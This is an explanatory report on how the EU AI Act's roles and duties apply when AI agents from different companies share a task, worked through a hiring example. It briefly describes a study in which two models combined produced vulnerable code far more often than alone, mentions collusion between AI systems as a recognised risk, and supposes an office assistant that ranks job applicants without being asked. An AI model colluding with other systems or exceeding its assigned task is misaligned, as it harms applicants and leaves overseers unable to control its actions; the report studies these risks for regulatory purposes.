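# Who bears EU AI Act obligations when agents from several providers work together?

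## The AI Act's roles and how agents from different companies share a task

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it follows the pattern of EU product safety law. A company that sells an AI system for a sensitive use, such as hiring or credit scoring, must check the system against the Act's requirements before release. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that lawmakers added a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models late in the negotiations. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products.

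A company's duties under the Act depend on whether it makes a model or provides, resells or uses a system. These roles are easy to assign when one company sells a finished product and another uses it, but harder when one company's software hands parts of a job to software from other companies, as many AI agents now do.

### AI agents and the Act's definitions

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using outside tools, with little human involvement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five working characteristics. An agent breaks a goal into ordered sub-tasks, calls outside software such as databases, web browsers or calendars, and completes intermediate steps without a person approving each one. It also changes things outside itself, for example by sending an email or editing a record, and it checks the results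 and adjusts its plan. Nannini and colleagues consider the use of outside tools the main difference between an agent and a bare language model.

The Act does not define an agent. The term "Agentic AI" entered the Act in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it. The new Annex XIV lists codes for the kinds of AI that an independent assessment body may examine. One code for emerging technologies includes agentic AI, but the annex does not explain the term.

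The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after release, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every element of this definition. The autonomy element covers both an agent that needs confirmation for each action and one that acts alone, and the influence element covers an agent that alters outside records through its tools.

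The European Commission reaches the same conclusion in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its AI Act Service Desk. It does not treat agents as a separate category and considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model enough to cover them. It reasons that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface, which recital 97 of the Act treats as a component of a system. The Commission says "typically" because people use "agent" for different kinds of software. It also calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary at this stage" and leaves open whether the AI Office, its supervisory body for general-purpose models, will develop a separate strategy for agents.

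So the Act applies to agents, but researchers disagree about how well it fits them. Nannini and colleagues regard the missing definition of agents as deliberate, since a law about AI systems in general needs no revision each time engineers change the architecture. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems, but argue that the Act assumes, without saying so, that a system has clear limits at release, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the companies involved have clearly separate roles. They consider these assumptions brittle for agents. Both views can be right, because the Act's definition of an AI system can cover an agent even where its rules on roles fit the agent badly.

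### Passing part of a task to another company's agent

For example, an employer with a job to fill might use an assistant that it bought through a reseller, company D. Company A built the assistant on a general-purpose model from company M. The assistant reads the applicants' files through a connector that company T publishes as open-source software. It has an agent from company B rank the CVs and an agent from company C schedule the interviews. The assistant is the "orchestrator", the agent that receives the task and passes parts of it to other agents. B's and C's agents are "called agents", which do their parts at the orchestrator's request.

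Google used nearly the same example to launch Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring manager who gives an agent a job listing, a location and a set of skills. The agent works with specialised agents to find candidates. The manager then directs it to schedule interviews, and another agent helps with background checks.

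A delegation over A2A begins with discovery. Company B publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that lists the agent's skills, address, supported protocol versions and security requirements. The card normally sits at a fixed path on the company's own web domain, where any orchestrator can fetch it (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). There is no single worldwide register. An organisation can use a public catalogue, keep an internal one, or enter the addresses of particular agents in advance (Jones and Blount, 2026, *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*). A company can also sign its card so that a caller can check that nobody has altered it, but the signature is not evidence that the agent ranks CVs well.

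The card is public, but the address that accepts work normally requires authentication. Either A or the employer therefore needs access to B's service, and the protocol does not specify which. Once connected, the assistant sends a message with the job description and the CVs. B's agent can answer a simple request directly or open a task with its own identifier. The task is then submitted or in progress. It can pause when B's agent needs more information or an authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. B's agent returns the output, here a ranked list, as what the protocol calls an artifact.

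According to Ghumare, A2A treats the called agent as opaque, so Company A gets the agent's card, the task's identifier and its changing status, but cannot see the agent's model, tools, memory or plan. B's agent may use further tools of its own to produce the ranking, and the protocol does not require B to disclose them to A.

The connector from company T instead uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to link AI applications to tools and data. An MCP tool has a described input and output, and the application that calls it controls the connection and the security boundary around it. The project, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits when it released a new version of the specification on 28 July 2026. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), A2A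 joined MCP in August 2026 at the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body whose backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Companies have begun to link their agents in this way. According to Google Cloud, agents from Tyson Foods and Gordon Food Service share product data and sales leads over A2A. Google Cloud also says more than 150 organisations support A2A, though that figure is only a rough indication of how many tasks involve agents from different companies.

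The choice of protocol does not determine anyone's legal position. Jones and Blount point out that a company can offer a simple A2A skill as an MCP tool, and that one system may expose both interfaces. B's ranking agent is an AI system under Article 3(1) whichever protocol the assistant uses to reach it. A connector that only fetches files probably falls outside the definition, because it draws no inferences from them.

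Many products also run several agents inside one company. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, mentions interfaces that delegate document processing to smaller models or coordinate several agents, all under one provider's control. If A had built the ranking and scheduling functions itself and sold them as part of the assistant, A would be the provider of the whole product and could inspect every step. Nugteren is mainly concerned with interactions that, like those in the hiring case, cross company boundaries and leave no single actor with full visibility.

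### The roles belong to companies

The Act's main roles for AI systems are these:

- A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The same term applies to a company that does this with a general-purpose model.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.
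- A distributor is a company in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes the system available on the EU market.
- An importer is established in the EU and places on the market a system that carries the name or trademark of someone outside it.

*Article 3* defines "placing on the market" as the first supply of a system or model on the EU market, and "making available" as any commercial supply there, paid or free. "Putting into service" includes a company's own first use of a system, so an employer that built a hiring agent for itself would be a provider even if it never sold the agent.

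All of these roles belong to people, companies or public bodies. The Act's umbrella term, "operator", covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, but not software. When A's assistant sends CVs to B's agent, the assistant does not become a deployer of that agent, even if no person told it to send them. If sending the CVs counts as using B's agent, the deployer is the company under whose authority the agent is used.

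One company can hold several roles at once. A would be both provider and deployer if it used the assistant to recruit its own staff. It would provide both a model and a system if it had trained the model itself. The Act calls a company that builds a model into a system a "downstream provider". According to the table of terms from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, this applies whether the model is the company's own or comes from another company under contract. B provides its own agent and may also be a third-party supplier, the usual name for a company whose system, model, tool or service goes into another company's high-risk system.

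Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act applies to providers that place systems or models on the EU market, wherever those providers are established, and to systems whose output is used in the EU. B could therefore run its ranking agent from another continent and still have duties under the Act.

### The model and the system carry separate duties

Nannini and colleagues explain that when one company builds an agent on another's general-purpose model, the Act regulates both the model and the resulting AI system. Chapter V covers the model and places duties on its provider, here company M. The AI system here is A's assistant. If it is high-risk, Chapter III places one set of duties on its provider and another on its deployer.

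M's duties depend on what its model can do across many tasks, while A's heaviest duties depend on the assistant's purpose. M's duties therefore stay the same whether A's customers use the assistant to recruit staff or to plan travel. M has additional duties if its model counts as posing systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. This category is relevant to agents because the European Commission states that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk.

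In the hiring case, the assistant, the ranking agent and the scheduling agent are three AI systems, each probably built on a general-purpose model. All three might use M's model, or B and C might each use a different one. A cannot tell which from the protocol.

The Commission has sole competence for general-purpose models and acts through the AI Office, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. According to Recital 31 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, however, the AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or providers within the same corporate group, developed both. Even then, national authorities remain responsible for some sectors. Because A and M are unrelated companies, a national authority ordinarily supervises A's assistant, while M answers to the AI Office for the model.

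### When the duties start

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which were to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The dates that matter for agents are now as follows.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and most prohibited practices |
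| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models (Chapter V) |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for systems that interact with people or generate content (Article 50) |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I |

Providers of content-generating systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to meet the Act's duty to mark artificial content. Article 25, which covers changes of provider and cooperation between suppliers, is in the high-risk chapter, so for hiring systems it too applies from 2 December 2027.

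The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the European Union's amending text bases this exemption on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, so A could keep selling an unchanged assistant to new customers after December 2027. Makers may revise their agents often, so whether an agent stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

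### Starting roles in the hiring case

| Company | Part in the case | Starting role |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Uses the assistant to fill a job | Deployer of A's assistant |
| A | Sells the assistant under its own name | Provider of an AI system and downstream provider of M's model |
| M | Makes the model beneath the assistant | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| D | Resells the assistant | Distributor |
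| B | Offers the agent that ranks CVs | Provider of its own AI system |
| C | Offers the agent that schedules interviews | Provider of its own AI system |
| T | Publishes the open-source connector | Supplier of a tool, probably not an AI system |

Some of these entries depend on details. D is a distributor if the assistant is already on the EU market or A is established in the EU. If A is based elsewhere and D is the first to supply the assistant in the EU, D is an importer. The employer is the deployer of the assistant it bought, but whether it also deploys B's and C's agents depends on who has authority over their use. T's open-source licence may exempt it from the duty to agree terms with the provider of a high-risk system, since the Act exempts many free and open-source tools.

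B is the most exposed. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, and Nannini and colleagues place agents that screen and rank applicants in the same class. C's agent only arranges meetings and looks far less sensitive on its own. But the Act can treat linked components as one system, and Article 25 can make a distributor, a deployer or another company the provider of a high-risk system in place of the original provider.

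## When linked agents count as one high-risk system, and who is its provider

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, so classification comes before identifying the provider. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, unless an exemption applies. Point 4(a) of that annex covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, such as by filtering applications or evaluating candidates.

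### Intended purpose

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as shown in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider must assess this purpose before release. If B markets an agent for ranking job applicants, the agent is high-risk before any employer has used it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the most detailed official reading of the test. According to the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, so B's agent stays in the category even if a recruiter reviews every ranking.

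Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a listed use but do little to shape the decision. An exempt system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. A system is never exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as work performance or reliability.

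B's agent is unlikely to qualify. The Commission does not accept scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, and an agent that predicts from a CV how well someone will do a job is almost certainly profiling that person. C's agent is more likely to qualify. The Commission gives the example of a tool that books interviews according to calendars and candidates' availability, which it considers exempt because the task is purely logistical. C would still have to document its assessment and register the agent in an EU database.

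Many agents have no single purpose. If a provider presents its system as useful across many contexts and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Terms of service that ban use for hiring do not help if the provider's examples or product positioning promote that use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials, which presumably include the Agent Card if other software uses it to find the agent. A sample request such as "rank these CVs" on B's card would undercut an exclusion of hiring in B's contract.

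*Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), by the software trade association BSA, argues that this approach turns a test of purpose into a test of capability, because no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. But the Commission only asks providers to exclude such uses coherently in their materials, not to make them impossible. BSA's objection is stronger where a provider is silent about a use. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse separately from intended purpose, and the Commission repeats the distinction in its draft. Yet hiring could count as an intended purpose of a system whose provider never mentioned it, largely because that use was foreseeable.

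### Several agents as one system

The European Commission's draft guidelines deal with linked agents in a few sentences. If several AI systems form part of a more complex one and together materially influence a decision about one person, through either their "combined intended purpose" or their joint outputs, they should be "treated as a single AI system for the purpose of high-risk classification". The Commission wants to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into parts. It applies the same principle to agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, as long as the actions or components "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose".

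Suppose A's assistant extracts each applicant's work history, B's agent scores it, and the assistant drops everyone below a certain score. The extraction could be exempt on its own, since the Commission's examples of exempt tools include a similar one for organising CVs. Once A links the extraction to the scoring and the cut-off, it is part of a system that decides who gets an interview, and the exemption no longer applies.

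C's agent is harder to classify. A procedural function linked to a high-risk system can stay exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and does not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. Booking interviews for people whom B's agent has already ranked seems to meet these conditions. But in a later paragraph the Commission also withholds the exemption from a system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whatever the agents do together. On a literal reading of that paragraph, C would lose its exemption as soon as its agent answered a call from A's assistant.

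That literal reading is probably wrong. The paragraph refers back to a passage about natural persons, but was apparently meant to refer to the one on linked systems, which does require a shared high-risk purpose. The law firm Freshfields also describes the exception for separable components as still available. But C cannot rely on that exception with confidence until the Commission corrects the wording.

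BSA fears that a company with a low-risk system could acquire high-risk duties because another company that it does not control built the system into a hiring tool. This is a real risk for C, whose agent already works in recruitment. The risk is smaller for the provider of, for example, a translation agent with no hiring purpose, because that agent does not need the Article 6(3) exemption and its provider is unaffected when the exemption is unavailable.

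The Commission does not say who the provider of the combined system is. Its draft covers only whether a system is high-risk and leaves the division of responsibilities to separate guidelines. This is somewhat circular because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider intends. It is hard to identify a "combined intended purpose" without first deciding whose intentions count.

Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, reads the draft as requiring classification to reflect the actual configuration and combined impact of the system "as deployed". A can do this if it chooses the agents before release, but if the assistant chooses them at run time, the final configuration does not yet exist when A has to make its assessment.

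The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the consultation ran until 23 July 2026. The text was still a draft in September, when BSA asked for changes to the paragraphs on linked systems. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

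### How a company becomes the provider

Under the ordinary definition, an employer that commissions a hiring system for its own recruiters can be the provider, even if a contractor wrote the code. By the same definition, the provider of a combination of agents is probably the company that designed the links between them and released the result as its own product. Article 25(4) supports this reading because it distinguishes the provider of a high-risk system from other companies that supply AI systems, models or tools for use in it.

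Article 25(1) can then move the role to someone else. According to the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
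- It modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

Company D would meet the rebranding condition if it resold A's hiring assistant under its own name. A and D could still agree in their contract that A keeps the obligations, because the Act expressly allows for such agreements when a company rebrands a system. It has no similar wording for modifications or changes of purpose, so a clause in B's terms that names B's customer as the provider would not settle who the provider is in those cases.

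Once the role moves, the initial provider is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system". It generally has to help the new provider, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The word "specific" matters for a hosted service such as B's, where many customers call the same software. B presumably loses the role only for the changed use and keeps it for its other customers, but Article 25 does not explain how to divide a shared service.

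### Agents that learn after release

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. Providers of hiring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so whether a change counts as substantial depends largely on what B writes in its own documentation.

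Suppose B's agent remembers which candidates an employer invited and adjusts its later rankings. If B documented how the memory works and how far it can shift the scores, the adjustments are planned changes. If the rankings drift beyond those limits, the change may well be a substantial modification. But Article 25(1) applies to a third party that makes the modification, and an employer that merely used the agent as instructed has a good argument that it made none. If that argument holds, B would remain the provider and have to assess the agent again. The answer would probably differ if the employer went against B's instructions and retrained the agent on its own past hiring decisions.

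A has a similar problem when its assistant replaces one called agent with another. If A assessed the assistant with B's agent, switching to a different ranking agent could be a substantial modification of the combined system. A could try to plan for this by defining a class of acceptable agents and the tests each must pass. An assessment that allowed any agent with a suitable card would give little evidence that the combination meets the Act's requirements. All of this is inference from the text, since the high-risk rules for hiring do not apply until December 2027.

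### Four versions of the hiring case

In the simplest version, B sells its agent for ranking applicants and A sells its assistant for recruitment. B is the provider of a high-risk system under the ordinary definition, no matter which software calls its agent. A is very likely the provider of the combined system, because it chose the hiring purpose and designed the links. A cannot rely on B's compliance alone, since B's scores and A's cut-off together determine who gets an interview. If A also presented B's agent to customers under its own name, the rebranding rule could make A the provider of that agent too. The employer that uses the assistant as instructed is a deployer.

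Now suppose B sells a general agent for ranking documents and clearly excludes hiring in its contract, marketing and Agent Card. A's recruitment assistant finds the agent at run time and sends it CVs anyway. B's agent was not high-risk when B released it, but someone has now put it to a high-risk use. Article 25(1) applies if that person or company has modified the agent's intended purpose.

The assistant itself cannot be that "third party", because the Act gives its roles to people, companies and public bodies. Article 25 does not settle who is, but A is the most plausible candidate because it sells the assistant for hiring, decides how the assistant searches for other agents, and could make it respect the exclusions on those agents' cards. A could reply that it never chose B's agent and changed nothing in it, and that "modify" implies a deliberate act. The employer is a weaker candidate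 if it only described the vacancy and never saw which agents the assistant used.

The dispute matters less if A is already the provider of the combined system, because A must then ensure that the whole product meets the high-risk requirements, whether or not it also became the provider of B's agent. The dispute still matters to B, which would want to show that any high-risk system containing its agent has another provider. It also matters to A in practice, because B's exclusion may leave A without a right to B's documentation.

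In the third version, the employer links the agents itself. It buys a general assistant from A and a document-ranking agent from B, whose terms both exclude use in hiring, and instructs the assistant to send every application to B's agent. Because a company made this decision, the text on changed purpose fits well, and the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It may also be the provider under the ordinary definition, if connecting finished products counts as developing a system and using the result internally counts as putting it into service under its own name. Both points are less certain, especially if the "development" consists of a few choices in a settings menu.

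If the employer instead buys agents that their providers sell for recruitment and connects them as the instructions allow, it looks like an ordinary deployer of several high-risk systems. If it adds a rule for eliminating candidates that none of the providers foresaw, it may have made a substantial modification or created a new combined system. Either could give the employer a provider's duties, even if it wrote no code.

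In the last version, no company set a hiring purpose. A manager asks a general office assistant to find the best five people in a folder of applications, and the assistant passes the files to B's general ranking agent. If A advertised the assistant for any office task and did not exclude hiring, the Commission's draft would treat the hiring purpose as A's own. The same reasoning could apply to B. So under the draft, a provider's broad marketing would establish a hiring purpose in many cases that seem to lack one.

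If A and B both properly excluded hiring, the next possible provider is the employer, whose manager asked for the ranking. Article 25(1) does not specify whether one such request modifies the system's intended purpose or merely uses the system outside that purpose. A standing instruction to handle every vacancy this way would be much stronger evidence of a modification.

The case is harder if the manager asks the assistant only to tidy an inbox and the assistant starts ranking the applications it finds there. Neither provider intended this, and nobody at the employer requested it. According to the European Commission, a system whose intended purpose does not include a listed use cannot be high-risk under Annex III. Software could then rank the applicants without any provider having high-risk duties. Foreseeability alone does not turn a misuse into an intended purpose, even if an authority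 argues that A should have foreseen the behaviour.

### Purpose, behaviour or autonomy

Nannini and colleagues hold that an agent's duties follow from what it does. In their view, a platform whose agents can take on almost any task must either restrict the uses or build for the strictest tier those uses could reach. The Commission's draft leads to much the same choice for general-purpose agents. The principle does not quite describe the Act, however, because Article 6 depends on intended purpose, and an agent's behaviour is at most evidence of that purpose. It is still good practical advice for A, which can avoid most of the uncertainty by blocking hiring tasks or preparing for the high-risk rules from the start.

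Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's assumption of a fixed product with clear limits is wrong for agents. The four versions support this view only in part. The rules are fairly clear when a company sells a hiring product or deliberately assembles one. They become unreliable when software chooses the other agents after release, or takes on a hiring task without being asked. BSA prefers to leave the matter to Article 25, so that each high-risk system has one identifiable provider. That would protect B from A's choices, but it does not help when no company has clearly made the choice.

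Another option, which Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo proposed in 2025, is to make a high level of autonomy a ground for classifying a system as high-risk, rather than relying on purpose alone. This would cover the office assistant that ranks applicants without being asked. It could also cover an autonomous agent that only books travel, while a ranking agent that performs a single step on request might not qualify on this ground, so its classification would still depend on Annex III. Nugteren observes that one provider often controls all the agents in a product. Such a product can be highly autonomous and still have a clear provider, so autonomy is a poor guide to whether responsibility is unclear.

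Lawmakers could address that problem more directly by giving duties to whoever provides the orchestrator. In the hiring case this would be A, which controls how the assistant finds and selects other agents. But A may not be able to inspect those agents, and it may not control which ones are chosen if the employer sets the selection rules.

The Act already requires the Commission to consider how autonomously a system acts, among other criteria, when it decides whether to add uses to Annex III under Article 7. But the Commission can add only particular uses in the areas that Annex III already covers. A general rule making systems high-risk because of their autonomy would probably require the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

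### The promised guidelines on providers

The Commission must issue further guidelines on these questions. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96*, they must cover how Article 25 applies and what substantial modification means in practice. The Digital Omnibus added Article 26, on deployers, to the list. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* records that the Commission planned both the value-chain guidelines and those on substantial modification for 2026.

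In a footnote to its May draft, the European Commission says the value-chain guidelines are still being prepared and promises to explain in more detail when the three conditions in Article 25(1) apply. It does not mention agents that select other companies' agents at run time.

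## What the other companies in the chain must do

If A is the provider of the combined hiring system, A must show that the whole product meets the high-risk requirements, although B, C, M and T hold much of the evidence. Article 25 requires some of these companies to share that evidence. The Act also gives separate duties to M as a model provider, to the reseller D and to the employer.

### Former providers

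Article 25(2) applies to a company that is no longer the provider of a particular system. This could happen to B if an employer retrained B's ranking agent on the employer's own past hiring decisions. Under the amended text, which the AI Act Service Desk reproduces, B must cooperate closely with the employer as the new provider. Where relevant, B must provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. The Act still protects B's trade secrets, so the employer could probably obtain bias test results and a test account, but not the agent's source code.

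B owes none of this if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. That exception does not apply if B sold the agent for hiring, but it does apply to a general document-ranking agent whose terms exclude recruitment. An employer that became the provider by using such an agent for hiring would have no right to B's documentation. It would have to persuade B to help, test the agent from outside, or choose another one.

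After a change of purpose, the duty to cooperate is therefore fairly narrow. It applies mainly when B sold the agent for another specific purpose, such as sorting legal documents, and did not forbid high-risk uses. If B had marketed the agent for any ranking task, B would probably have been a high-risk provider from the start.

### Suppliers and the written agreement

In the ordinary hiring case, B, C, M and T are third-party suppliers to A and have not lost any role, so Article 25(4) applies. It requires A and each supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that A needs to comply fully with the Act. The amended text lists AI models alongside AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, so it clearly covers M as well as B and C.

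T is exempt if it offers its connector to the public under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so M would still need an agreement with A even if it released its model openly. It is less clear whether an open-source agent is exempt, because the exemption lists tools, services, processes and components but not AI systems. One could argue, however, that a called agent is a component of A's product. A web service is not exempt merely because it is free of charge.

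The Act does not list what the agreement must contain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, derives a list from the duties of high-risk providers. For risk management, A could ask B which risks it has identified and how it tested for them. For data governance, A could ask about the composition of the training data and the results of bias assessments. A would also want to know how accuracy varies between contexts and what reduces it. Logs are particularly difficult because a provider that uses a supplier's service through an interface typically cannot see the supplier's logs.

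Schnurr reads Article 25(4) as requiring suppliers to give A only the information it needs to meet a specific obligation, and suggests that A may ask for more when the supplier's product has more influence on the system's risks. On that test, A could ask much more about B's scores, which help decide who gets an interview, than about C's calendar bookings. Schnurr also proposes that suppliers send very sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party rather than to A. But under Article 25(4) suppliers owe the duty to A, so sending the material to an authority instead would need further guidance.

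### Agents that meet at run time

Companies can only make a written agreement if they know about each other. When A's assistant finds B's agent in a public catalogue and sends it CVs a second later, A may not know that B exists, and B may not know that its agent is part of a hiring system. Schnurr concludes that requiring a written agreement "appears infeasible for relationships that only manifest at runtime".

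Schnurr proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning that system. B would then collect what it needs from its own model supplier and pass it to A, so A would not have to find and contract with that supplier. B could also opt out by clearly excluding high-risk uses, unless its marketing or other conduct showed that it knew of the use and accepted it.

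Recital 88 gives this reading some support, because it refers to inputs that the provider has incorporated into its system, which suggests a deliberate choice. But Article 25(4) itself is wider. It covers whatever is "used or integrated" in a high-risk system, and an agent that ranks CVs on request is surely used. Schnurr also acknowledges that the article barely addresses what B's own suppliers owe to B. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to its series of papers. The views are Schnurr's own, but companies that sell AI inputs would benefit from a narrow duty.

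A narrow duty would relieve B without reducing A's obligations. Even if A cannot get the information, it has to show that the hiring system is accurate and that it has managed the risks. The safest course for A is to let the assistant choose only among agents whose providers have already signed an agreement. The assistant could still select an agent at run time, but from a private catalogue rather than the open web.

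Standard terms might allow a wider choice. An A2A address normally requires authentication, so someone has usually registered for B's service and accepted its terms before the first call. Those terms could specify the documentation and assistance that Article 25(4) requires. But if the employer opened the account, the contract is between B and the employer, and the article calls for one between B and A. Terms that only set prices and disclaim liability would not be enough in either case.

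Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for such contracts. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) cover contracts between a public buyer and its supplier, so they would help a public employer buying from A more than they would help A deal with B. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells finds the accompanying commentary unhelpful and the clauses' content essentially unchanged from the earlier version. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a private set of templates, includes a clause on third-party suppliers to providers, but it predates the 2026 amendments.

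Even good templates have limits. Schnurr points out that voluntary cooperation may fail just when something has gone wrong, and that a supplier may be much stronger than its customer. A small company in A's position, for example, has little power to make a large model provider accept its terms.

### The model provider

M has duties to A even without an agreement between them. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and to give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limitations. Providers of openly licensed models without systemic risk are exempt, but may still owe A an agreement under Article 25(4). Schnurr considers the documentation template in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice a natural starting point for A's requests, but notes that high-risk duties may require more. The Code is voluntary, and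 model providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

M's documentation can also reach the authority that supervises A. Under the Code's transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July, national authorities can ask the AI Office to request it from M. The chapter specifically mentions high-risk systems whose provider is not the model's provider.

If M's model poses systemic risk, Article 55 also requires M to evaluate the model and to assess and mitigate those risks. The Code's safety chapter applies these duties to agents in some detail. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that M must test the model in realistic conditions, including as part of an agent that uses tools over a series of actions. The Code lists collusion and failed coordination with other AI systems among the sources of risk. According to Nugteren, it also calls for techniques that make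 "ecosystems" of agents safe.

Tests of a single model can show whether it tends to collude, but Nugteren argues that they cannot detect behaviour that exists only when different models interact. Nugteren cites a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. The experiment shows that two models can pass separate tests and still be unsafe in combination. It does not predict how often ordinary cooperation between agents fails, because it concerned deliberate misuse and used models that are now old.

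*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) observes that the Code gives no guidance on mitigating risks between agents, or on whether model providers have any responsibility for them. Nugteren suggests dividing the work according to what each company can see. M would document how its model is known to behave with other models and state where it has not tested this. A and the employer would test the actual combination, using scenarios such as conflicting instructions. This division seems the most workable because M cannot test A's assistant with B's agent.

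A could take on a model provider's duties by modifying M's model. Under the indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning on a few thousand recruitment conversations would fall far below it. A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification.

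*Agents and the EU Act*, by the security software company Netskope, adds that attaching an agent to a model does not count as modifying the model. A can therefore give M's model new tools, or connect it to B's agent, without taking on duties under Articles 53 and 55. A is still responsible for the resulting hiring system.

### The distributor and agent marketplaces

D mostly has to check paperwork. Before D supplies A's high-risk assistant, Article 24 requires it to verify that the assistant has the CE marking, which indicates conformity with EU product rules, and comes with the EU declaration of conformity and instructions. D must also check that A has given its name and contact details and has a quality management system. If D has reason to think the assistant does not comply, D must stop supplying it until A corrects the problem. D must also act on problems that emerge after a sale and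 cooperate with authorities.

Article 24 does not require D to test the assistant or investigate every agent it might call. D may therefore sell a product with complete papers, and the product's behaviour may later change because the assistant has started using a different ranking agent. D must respond if it learns that this change has made the product non-compliant, but A or the employer will often notice first.

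An online marketplace for agents may be a distributor, depending on how it operates. A marketplace that sells access to B's agent, bills the customer and runs the service on its own servers very likely is one, because it supplies the agent commercially. A public catalogue that only links to Agent Cards probably is not, because the customer gets the service from B. Other marketplaces could fall between these two models, and neither the Act nor the Commission's guidance addresses agent marketplaces specifically.

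A marketplace could also be one of A's suppliers. Schnurr describes cloud services that offer models from several companies, where the customer has a contract with the cloud service but not with the model's maker. If A obtained B's agent through such a marketplace, the marketplace would be the natural party to the Article 25(4) agreement and would need to get the necessary information from B.

### The employer

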